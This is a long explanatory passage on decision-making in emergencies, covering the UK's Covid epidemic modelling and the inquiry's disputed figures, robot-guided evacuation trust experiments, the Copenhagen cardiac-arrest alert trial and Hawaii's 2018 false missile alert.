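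Measurement is the better basis for deciding whether to move people who are safe indoors for now. Withholding a wind forecast from people already leaving seems harder to justify. Running the simulation with many possible release times would address part of the regulator's objection, since it could show, for example, that the plume reaches village B in 60% of cases and village A in 10%. Those figures would still depend on assumptions about the reactor.

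### How an agent-based epidemic model works

An agent-based model simulates individuals instead of totals. For an epidemic, the program creates a population that matches census data and gives each person an age, a household and often a school or workplace. It then advances in steps of a few hours to a day. At each step, every infectious person has a chance of infecting others at home, at work or in the neighbourhood, and the program draws random numbers to decide who catches the disease. Infected people later recover, go to hospital or die, with chances that depend on their age.

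To test a policy, modellers change the contacts in the simulation. Closing schools removes contacts between classmates and might add some at home. Because chance affects every run, they run each scenario several times and look at the average and spread of the results.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose 100 people are infected, and each generation of infections takes 6.5 days. If R stays the same, the tenth generation, 65 days later, has 100 × R^10 new infections. In a simple model where everyone mixes with everyone, the share of people infected by the end of the epidemic, z, roughly satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

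| R | New infections in the tenth generation | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | Almost none |
| 1.1 | 259 | 18% |
| 2.0 | 102,400 | 80% |
| 2.4 | 634,000 | 88% |

Raising R from 2.0 to 2.4 gives six times as many new infections after two months, but increases the share of people eventually infected in an unchecked epidemic only from 80% to 88%. R therefore affects when hospitals fill up much more than it affects the final number of infections. Around R = 1, a small change determines whether there is an epidemic at all.

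Early in an outbreak, modellers have to infer R from how fast cases double. SPI-M-O (2020), a committee of modellers that advised the UK government, agreed that the doubling time had the most effect on how severe a worst case would be, and chose 3.3 days for planning. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London put the true figure in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Over three weeks, infections multiply by about 32 if they double every 4.2 days and by about 82 if they double every 3.3 days.

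### Report 9

Ferguson's team published Report 9 on 16 March 2020. It used CovidSim, an agent-based model the team had originally built for pandemic flu. The team assumed an initial R of 2.4, with alternatives from 2.0 to 2.6. They also assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die and that 4.4% would need hospital treatment, almost a third of them in critical care.

In the simulation, about 510,000 people died in Great Britain if there were no measures and people did not change their behaviour. About 81% of the population of 66 million caught the disease, and a fatality rate of 0.9% among them gives a similar figure of about 480,000 deaths. Varying R between 2.0 and 2.6 changed the death toll only from about 410,000 to 550,000, while doubling the fatality rate would have doubled it.

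The report then compared two strategies. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it. Sick people would isolate at home, their households would quarantine and people over 70 would reduce their contacts. This roughly halved deaths to 250,000, but patients would still need about eight times as many critical care beds as the country could provide. Suppression aimed to push R below 1 by having everyone reduce their contacts and, in most versions, closing schools and universities. It kept deaths far lower, but the epidemic returned whenever the measures ended, so they would have to be in place much of the time until there was a vaccine.

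Both strategies depended on guesses about how people would behave. For example, the report assumed that 70% of sick people and 50% of their households would follow the rules. Within days, Chen Shen, Nassim Taleb and Yaneer Bar-Yam objected that the report left out contact tracing, which they thought could stop the epidemic from returning.

Report 9 probably mattered mainly because it was public and compared the strategies side by side. Merrick (2020) is somewhat sceptical of the popular account that it shocked the government into a lockdown, pointing out that pubs and restaurants could stay open on 16 March and that the lockdown was still a week away. The report's estimate of deaths wasn't new either. Grey and MacAskill say in a special report that the government's modelling committee had warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths, and The Independent reported that Matt Hancock, then health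 secretary, said officials had told him in January that the worst case was 820,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard that on 10 March Ferguson had also emailed an adviser in Downing Street another paper, on when to impose restrictions, because he was keen for the prime minister to see it.

### The quality of the code

In March 2020, Ferguson said he had written the code more than 13 years earlier, in thousands of undocumented lines of the programming language C. Software engineers from Microsoft and elsewhere helped tidy it before Imperial released a version in late April. Critics, including professional programmers, called it unreliable and said no government should have used it.

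Their most specific complaint was that the program could give different results from the same random seed. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so two runs with the same seed should match exactly. If they don't, programmers find it much harder to tell a mistake from chance. The developers fixed faults of this kind and replied that the differences hardly affected averages over many runs. They were probably right about the averages, but the critics were also right that outsiders should have been able to check the code before ministers relied on its results.

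Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who helps run a scheme for checking scientific code, reran the released version in mid-2020 and obtained results close to those in the report's main tables. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Ken Rice, Ben Wynne and colleagues in Edinburgh also reproduced the main results. They found that adding school closures to some other measures increased total deaths in the model. With schools closed, more people avoided infection in the first wave, but they then caught the disease in a larger second wave when the measures ended without a vaccine.

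A successful rerun shows that the published numbers came from the program and its inputs, but the inputs can still be wrong. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, varied the inputs systematically. CovidSim has 940 inputs, and the results depended mostly on 19. The relative uncertainty in the output could be up to three times that in those inputs. Looking for bugs could not have revealed this problem, which was a more serious limit on what ministers could learn from the model.

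### How ministers used the models

The scenario with 510,000 deaths estimated what would happen if nobody did anything about the disease; it was not a forecast of what would happen. People did act, so the much lower toll of the first wave can't show that the figure was wrong.

Hallett (2025), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, writes in its second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that ministers failed to grasp this difference. In autumn 2020, modellers drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios, meaning the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. The government publicly used them to justify a second lockdown. When the outcome was less severe, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction, although the scenarios were not predictions.

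Some of the trouble was with basic concepts. Hallett quotes the private notes of Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who wrote in July 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "just couldn't get" doubling times. Modellers wrote explanatory papers, and two modellers joined the government's Covid taskforce part-time, but misunderstandings persisted. Hallett recommends a short training module on modelling that officials could give decision-makers at the start of an emergency.

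The modellers also had too little information about what ministers might do. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, told the inquiry that his committee was slow to model lockdowns in early March because it wasn't clear that anything so radical was politically acceptable. Ministers may have taken lockdown less seriously because they hadn't seen it modelled. Models also usually assume that people's behaviour stays constant unless a policy changes it, but people changed theirs substantially and often unpredictably.

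Getting scientists to agree also took time. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling committee, estimated that this delayed advice by at most two days, which Hallett considers worthwhile. Ferguson describes a longer delay in his statement. His group published an estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, but the committee didn't include such estimates in its consensus until after 1 March. This delay of more than two weeks mattered because the number of deaths in a scenario is proportional to the fatality rate.

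No comparable model existed for the economy. The Treasury told the inquiry that it couldn't meaningfully estimate the overall cost of having a lockdown or of not having one. In September 2020 a paper for the chancellor called a short lockdown "catastrophic", but didn't analyse what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. Under the cost-loss rule, ministers had an uncertain estimate of the loss L and hardly any estimate of the cost C.

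Even with better estimates, the decision would have belonged to ministers. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), scientific advisers give advice, and elected politicians must balance it against everything else. But ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concludes that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility and may have contributed to the abuse of scientists. The distinction between advising and deciding also matters legally, since prosecutors in Italy have put scientific advisers on trial.

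### The 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also relied on a model. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* said that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from a study by Knock and colleagues at Imperial, which estimated a 48% reduction in deaths. The estimate is counterfactual, so nobody can check it against what happened. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported the figure but did not mention in its opening summary that it came from a model.

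Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have often criticised lockdowns, accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower complaint in February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, its head, Ed Humpherson, objected to the statement in the inquiry report's executive summary that modelling had "established" the reduction.

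Humpherson also found that the 23,000 figure was an estimate of the lives saved by bringing in all the measures a week earlier, not just the lockdown. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown of 23 March. In the same model, moving only the lockdown would have saved fewer people, but nobody has published how many.

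In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in summaries. He said the main report used more cautious language and based its conclusion on all the evidence, not on one model. That is a fair answer on certainty, but his answer on the voluntary measures is weaker. He says only that the original paper hadn't made the point clear and that it doesn't change the position. The conclusion that earlier action would have saved many lives is still very likely right, because infections were doubling about every four days. But the 23,000 figure doesn't show how much of the benefit would have needed legal compulsion.

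### Learned stand-ins for slow simulations

Modellers could have explored their uncertainty more thoroughly if their simulations had been faster. Testing every combination of three values for each of CovidSim's 19 most important inputs would require 3^19 runs, or about 1.2 billion. At one second per run, this would take 37 years.

A learned approximation of the simulation, usually called a surrogate or emulator, avoids most of those runs. Developers run the slow simulation perhaps a few thousand times with different inputs and train a neural network to predict its outputs. The network can then estimate the result for new inputs almost instantly. For a nuclear accident, it could estimate the plume for thousands of combinations of wind and release time, but it couldn't determine what the reactor was doing.

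*Graph Neural Network Surrogates to Leverage Mechanistic Expert Knowledge*, by Schmidt, Zunker and colleagues, first released in 2024, describes a surrogate for a model of Covid-19 in Germany's 400 or so districts. The original model tracks groups of people by age and district instead of individuals. The surrogate was up to 28,670 times faster, with average errors of 10–27% over periods of 30 to 90 days. These errors are measured against the original simulation, not the real epidemic. If the simulation is wrong about how people behave, even a perfect surrogate will be wrong in the same way. The surrogate may also fail on inputs unlike its training data, as other learned models can.

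### Simulated people who run on a language model

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, might help simulate how people change their behaviour, which Covid models handled worst. Developers give the language model a description of a person, the latest news and what the neighbours are doing, then ask whether that person would stay at home or leave. The simulation uses the answer to set the person's contacts or route. Since asking separately for millions of people would be slow and expensive, developers can ask once for each type of person.

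A language model's answers may sound human without matching what people do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this for wildfires in *From Perceptions to Decisions*. Their system, FLARE, guides a language model through steps taken from theories of how people judge risk, then has it learn from its mistakes on earlier cases. They compared its predictions with surveys in which people who had been through wildfires said whether they had evacuated. Across three survey datasets, it did about 20% better on average than traditional behavioural models. This tests the predictions against real decisions, although people were recalling those decisions afterwards. It also tests one household at a time, while an evacuation planner needs to know how many cars will reach the same junction at once.

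The evidence for epidemics is weaker. In *Can a Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior and Inform Public Health Policy?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated people census-based backgrounds and a social network, and tested policies meant to make them more willing to get vaccinated. Some language models reproduced aspects of human behaviour, but the simulated people also gave answers that didn't fit their backgrounds. The researchers had to adjust the starting attitudes to match real ones, and they say their results shouldn't guide policy yet.

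Language models have a better record in forecasting, where predictions can be checked within weeks. In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict whether Covid hospital admissions would rise or fall, using case numbers, data on variants and the text of public health policies. It did better than existing models in tests covering all 50 US states over 19 months. But accurately forecasting next week's admissions doesn't show that the model can predict the effect of closing schools. Governments often introduced the policies in the training data when cases were already rising, so the model could learn to associate closures with growing epidemics.

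Another weakness of tests on past events is that a language model's training data may include accounts of those events. A model that correctly predicts that people stayed at home in April 2020 may only be reproducing what was in that data. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing on a fire or outbreak that happened after the training data ends, and by publishing the predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

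## Experiments on trust: an evacuation robot and an AI that listens to emergency calls

Researchers can also find out how people behave in an emergency by staging one. In an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published in 2016, people opened a door onto a smoky hallway and followed a guide robot that had lost its way a few minutes earlier. In a trial in Copenhagen, software that listens to emergency calls detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did hardly any better than those who didn't. The Copenhagen software is a machine-learning model, but the robot wasn't AI, because a hidden researcher steered it.

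### The robot in the smoke

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students, who weren't told what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

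The volunteer then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood lit with red lights, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had entered through was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

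In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed.

The other 16 volunteers took part in small exploratory studies of different kinds of failure. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so his figures mean that 11 of the 16 in the exploratory studies did too. A later article by the same team implies that two left by the marked exit, not three.

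In one variation, the robot pointed to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Most people still didn't use the safe exit, the door they had come in through, though some of them may only have stood and waited. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

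### Did they trust it too much?

Georgia Tech suggests that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) consider other explanations in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*. Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Several thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others smelled it but didn't feel they were in immediate danger. People may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they couldn't finish the study otherwise.

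Wagner and colleagues also suggest that people under stress focus on the most obvious route and ignore others. Many participants said they hadn't noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. If so, they may not have trusted the robot by the researchers' definition, which requires knowing there is an alternative. Although 81% said that following the robot showed they trusted it, Wagner and colleagues think they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

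The main result is also weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway people had entered through. Someone who didn't trust the robot might have gone the same way to avoid the smoke. The main experiment compared a robot that had erred with one that hadn't, so it can't show how many people would have chosen the back exit without a robot. The dark room is a much better test of over-trust, but it had very few participants.

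Even the main experiment is small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about 5% of the time. A large loss of trust is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one.

### The same mistake on a screen

The same researchers had found nearly the opposite in an online experiment. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find the exit of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. The robot led them straight out in 30 seconds, took a 90-second detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit. After a bad first round, the share of people who said they trusted the robot was 53% lower.

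Wagner and colleagues also found that one failure made people half as likely to follow the robot when the task was to escape an emergency. When only a $1 bonus was at stake, they were 30% less likely to follow it, and some people kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought it was better than no guide. Trust also dropped sharply in a simulated office building when the robot got lost on the way to a meeting room. The smoke experiment was an attempt to recreate that scenario in a real building.

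Much of this may be because the online versions asked people outright whether they wanted the robot's help, and the hallway experiment did not. The question made people think about the alternative. Many people never noticed the exit sign, which fits this explanation, but confirming it would require an experiment that varied only whether people were asked.

People can also be slow to notice that a robot has failed. In pilot tests for the maze, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that kept searching everywhere except at the exit. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes, and the researchers dropped that robot from the experiment.

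### Later experiments, with and without a crowd

A larger experiment with a physical robot confirmed that people tend to follow a robot's guidance in an evacuation. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in what they thought was an ordinary robot study. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers tested 112 people under various conditions, and about 95% followed the robot.

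*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition in detail. Fourteen people each read an article in a cubicle for four minutes before the alarm, and 12 of them then followed the robot. The robot again led to a real exit, and the researchers gave people no reason to prefer either of the two exits. These results provide little evidence about whether people would follow a robot into danger.

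Most of these participants had few other people to copy, which is unusual in a building fire. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow the robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another team's experiment in which a physical robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Being alone may therefore be a large part of why nearly all the participants in 2016 followed the robot.

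Virtual reality offers a cheaper way to run such tests. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study (one whose plan was fixed in advance) that repeated a physical robot evacuation in virtual reality. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched the physical version. This shows that a virtual emergency can stand in for a physically staged one, but not that either resembles a real fire. Wagner warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over.

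In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe an experiment with a virtual gunman attack that fixes two weaknesses of the smoke experiment. In one condition the robot shuts down, which shows what people do without its advice. The robot also tells participants beforehand that they may leave by any exit they can see, so they have less reason to think the experiment requires them to follow it.

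### Software that listens for cardiac arrest

A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what a frightened caller says, then explain what to do. Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people, and its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. They work on the phone all day, whereas the volunteers in the evacuation experiment met the guide robot only once.

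The Copenhagen software turns the sound of the call into text, and a second learned model estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words. It updates the estimate every second, using everything said so far (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). When the probability passes a preset threshold, a prominent alert can appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher may ignore the alert, but a dispatcher who accepts it should immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

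Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests that a national registry later confirmed. Blomberg and colleagues compared its accuracy with the dispatchers':

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly classed as no arrest | 97.4% | 99.6% |
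| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Most of the software's alerts were false because cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of calls. The software caught more arrests partly because it raised the alarm much more readily.

### The randomised trial

The researchers randomised only the calls that the software had flagged. A random number generator decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert or the software recorded it silently. The researchers analysed 654 of the 5,242 randomised calls. Most of the others turned out not to involve a cardiac arrest, and the researchers also excluded cases such as repeat calls and those where someone had already started resuscitation.

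| Confirmed arrests in the trial | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrest recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Resuscitation instructions started | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gap of 2.6 percentage points in recognition is compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 7 points, so the trial doesn't prove that the alert was useless.

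The test was also harder to pass than its designers intended. They had planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests without help, so the alert could have raised that rate by at most 9.5 points.

Blomberg and colleagues knew of no earlier published study of software that supports a dispatcher during a live call. The Copenhagen software didn't answer or rank calls. A person still spoke to every caller and decided what to send, so the trial is no evidence for letting a machine do either. This matters because software that classifies emergency calls is high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

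### Why an accurate alert changed so little

The software mostly recognised arrests that dispatchers would have caught anyway. Dispatchers recognised about 92% of the arrests in the trial, across both groups. For arrests outside the trial, which included all those the software had missed, their figure works out at only about 57%. The same calls were therefore probably difficult for both the software and the dispatchers, perhaps because the caller described the patient badly.

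The alert was also usually wrong when it contradicted the dispatcher. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people who weren't in cardiac arrest, so only about 3% of the alerts that would have changed what a dispatcher did were right. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was talking had good reason to disregard the alert.

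Ignoring those alerts may still have been the wrong policy. Under the cost-loss rule, a 3% chance of an arrest justifies a full response if the burden of a needless response is less than about 3% of the benefit of recognising an arrest. Acting on them would have meant about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised. If recognition saved one patient in ten (an invented figure), that would be about 280 needless responses for each life saved. The service would have made only 2.7% more emergency dispatches in all, but a physician sent to the wrong address can't help someone else.

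*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave dispatchers no explanation of its predictions. They couldn't tell whether an alert came from a description of gasping breath, which might be worth a follow-up question, or from a misheard word.

The alert also did not make dispatchers noticeably faster. They recognised the cardiac arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it. Dispatchers who saw the alert seem to have kept working through the call at their usual pace.

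### Two kinds of automation error

Early studies of automation bias in aviation, by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, distinguished two errors. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong prompt, such as by following a robot into a blocked room. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Someone who watches only how people respond to alerts will overlook errors of omission.

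The Copenhagen trial happens to contain a partial test for errors of omission. Dispatchers in the group with hidden alerts saw no alert during real cardiac arrests. If they had come to rely on the software to detect arrests, they should have missed many of these, but they recognised 90.5%.

This is encouraging, but dispatchers were unlikely to rely on the software under these conditions. The servers were too small, and the software failed to process about a quarter of calls, so dispatchers had good reason to keep listening for themselves. They might become less attentive with software that had worked reliably for ten years. The trial also can't show how they handled calls that the software didn't classify as suspected cases, because it randomised none of them.

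### An automated decision-maker against people

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes five decisions in a row about a disaster without human involvement. It judges whether a social media post is informative, what kind of humanitarian need it shows and how severe the damage is, then judges damage again from satellite and drone images. At each step, a learned model gives every option a confidence score, and a second program chooses an option or asks for more data. Dcruz and colleagues report that the system was 39% more accurate than people with experience of disasters, including victims and volunteers.

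The people worked without the confidence scores, so the result doesn't show whether AI advice would have helped them or whether they would have spotted its errors. The machine had also trained on posts and images that were already labelled. If those labels also served as the right answers in the test, the machine had an advantage, because it had learned how the labellers used them. For example, the researchers merged "mild damage" into "little or no damage", and a volunteer who had lived through a flood might reasonably draw that line elsewhere.

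Dcruz and colleagues acknowledge that the social media posts all come from 2017 and have noisy labels. Sorting the posts correctly is useful, but it is a very different task from choosing which street gets the only available boat. A better test would give experienced responders the same cases with and without the system's advice, include cases where the advice is wrong, and measure how often responders follow the advice.

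Field evidence of that kind is scarce. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies of people and AI working together in disasters, and they still call for rigorous evaluation in real conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to do so. Copenhagen's dispatchers could overrule the software but had difficulty knowing when they should.

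### Which remedies have measured effects

People rejected incorrect AI predictions more often when they had more time to decide, in an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues that Domfeh and Dancy describe. They disagreed with the predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds, so even with more time they accepted a wrong answer in about a third of cases. In an emergency call, the extra 15 seconds would use up most of the 20-second lead that the Copenhagen software had over the dispatchers.

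Rastogi's team then gave people more time when the model's confidence was low. Combined with explanations, this made people less likely to stick to the AI's first suggestion and improved the joint accuracy of person and machine. This is some evidence that a model's uncertainty can help people use its advice, but it doesn't show what would happen if a dispatcher only saw "60%" on a screen. The Copenhagen trial tested a single alert at a fixed threshold.

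Explanations also affect whether people follow a robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty et al., 2020) found that when the crowd in a simulated emergency was going another way, people were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself. This helps if the robot is right, but if explanations make people equally willing to follow bad directions, they increase over-trust. Designers should therefore test explanations on a robot that gives a plausible reason for choosing the wrong exit.

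Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have taught dispatchers more about the software, but they didn't compare different amounts of training. Reducing false alerts, which they also propose, may help more. Halving them would raise the share of true alerts from about 18% to 30%, giving dispatchers better reason to take each alert seriously. Raising the alert threshold would achieve this but would also miss more cardiac arrests, so the software itself would have to improve.

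Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's keeps their judgement independent, but neither the robot experiments nor the Copenhagen trial measured the effect of doing this. A dispatch centre could test it by holding each alert back for 20 seconds and showing it only if the dispatcher hadn't yet recognised a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers would then see far fewer alerts that told them what they already knew. But a larger share of the remaining alerts would be wrong, and the patients who most needed them would wait 20 seconds longer. The centre would have to decide beforehand whether dispatchers should send help on such an alert even when they doubt it.

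## False public alerts, from Hawaii in 2018 to Washington State in 2026

Officials who send warnings to the public often have less to check an alert against than Copenhagen's dispatchers, who could compare it with what the caller was telling them. Some officials have passed on false alerts to whole regions. In 2018 an officer in Hawaii warned everyone in the state of an incoming missile. In August 2026 an evacuation order for about 100 people in Utah reached thousands. That November, officials sounded tsunami sirens along the coast of Washington State, although the only tsunami warning was for Alaska. A person had to send each alert, and none of the systems was AI.

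### Hawaii's missile drill

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reconstructs the events of 13 January 2018 for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and broadcast networks. Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency had been running missile-attack drills for months. In each one, someone phoned the agency's warning room pretending to call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile. The officers on duty then sent a test message that was supposed to go no further than the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose gateway passes alerts to phones and broadcasters.

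Hawaii's 2018 drill used the real alert program. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, reproduces the drill's checklist. Officers only pretended to sound the sirens and lock the doors, but the checklist marked the step for activating the alert system as "actual".

The supervisor of the midnight shift ran one drill that night without trouble. He decided to run another during the 8 a.m. shift change because a handover is a difficult time to respond to an attack. He didn't tell the officers, but he told the day supervisor, who thought the drill was only for the departing shift. According to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert, Top Administrator Resigns* (2018), both supervisors were in the hallway when the call came through.

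The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, he had used the script for a real attack, which included the words "this is not a drill". At 8:07 the officer at the alert terminal opened a menu that listed live and test alerts together, and chose the live missile alert. A prompt asked whether he was sure he wanted to send "this Alert", the same wording that appeared before a test. He clicked yes, and people across Hawaii received an alert on their phones telling them to seek immediate shelter.

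### What the officer believed

The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators. In a written statement, he said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believed the threat was real. Wiley couldn't judge whether this was true, but noted that the officer had remembered the phrase correctly. The FCC's final report accepted his account, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

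The best remedy depends on what the officer believed. If he had picked the wrong item by accident, a prompt asking whhe wanted to send a "real world ballistic missile alert", as Oliveira recommended, would probably have stopped him. If he believed a missile was coming, he would have clicked yes to that prompt too, and someone else would have had to stop him. The other officers in the room knew it was an exercise, but the agency let one officer send a missile alert without asking anyone.

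Oliveira counted 26 earlier drills that had gone well, but that record is weak evidence that the drills were safe. If one drill in 20 led to a false alert, an agency would have about a 26% chance of getting through 26 drills without one. With each drill, the agency risked sending a false alert to phones across the state, for practice that a separate training program could have provided. Wiley reports that other alert programs commonly use separate log-ins or applications for tests and live alerts.

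The investigators disagree about training. Oliveira found that many officers considered their training inadequate for the alert program, which had replaced an older one only a month before the false alert. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, concluded in *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) that the vendor had trained the officers adequately. More training on the program probably wouldn't have helped an officer who had misunderstood the phone call.

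### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

The officer's own phone sounded a minute after he sent the alert, and the agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that it was false. The public waited much longer for an official correction on their phones. Wiley gives these times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
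| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having not known his Twitter password earlier |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction |
| 8:30 | Staff reach FEMA on their second attempt |
| 8:31 | A deputy branch chief logs in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones and broadcasters |

Cancelling the alert stopped equipment from repeating it, but didn't remove it from phones or send an all-clear. Staff spent the next quarter of an hour contacting counties and broadcasters. So many people phoned the agency that some couldn't get through.

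Officials later disagreed about FEMA's part in the delay. Oliveira found that the state agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. But the state agency's staff told the inspector general that they knew they didn't need permission, and had wanted advice because the first alert was so serious. FEMA asked one of the state agency's officials to change an account that said FEMA had given "authorization".

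The disagreement has limited importance because contacting FEMA took only about five of the 38 minutes. Fifteen minutes passed between the cancellation and the meeting about a correction, and another 14 between the log-in and the correction. Neither Wiley nor Oliveira explains why the last step took so long.

The agency had no plan for a false alert. Its planners had noticed within the previous two months that the checklist needed an all-clear message, but nobody had added one. Oliveira concluded that having one would have prevented the delay. A prepared correction, sent when staff cancelled the alert, would have gone out after about five minutes.

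The agency dismissed the officer and suspended another worker without pay, and its administrator resigned, according to Maui Now's *FCC Report*. The agency's other changes mattered more, because dismissing one unreliable officer does not prevent mistakes by the next. It now requires two officers to validate every alert and test, and it has written a correction in advance. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the FCC also advised agencies not to say "this is not a drill" in drills.

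### Alert programs without a preview

US states and counties buy their alert software from private companies. By February 2018, 1,030 authorities could send alerts through FEMA's gateway. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that before approving a vendor, FEMA checked only that the vendor's software could write and send a correctly formatted message. FEMA had recommended since 2015 that the software also let users preview and cancel alerts, but didn't require either feature.

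Some authorities used alerting software that lacked basic functions. Monterey Park, California, accidentally sent a live message instead of a test, and its software couldn't cancel it. Georgia tried to warn of a winter storm, but people received a message that referred to a civil emergency. Pennsylvania's software didn't let users preview a message before sending it. FEMA committed to adding the missing functions to its agreements with alerting authorities by October 2019.

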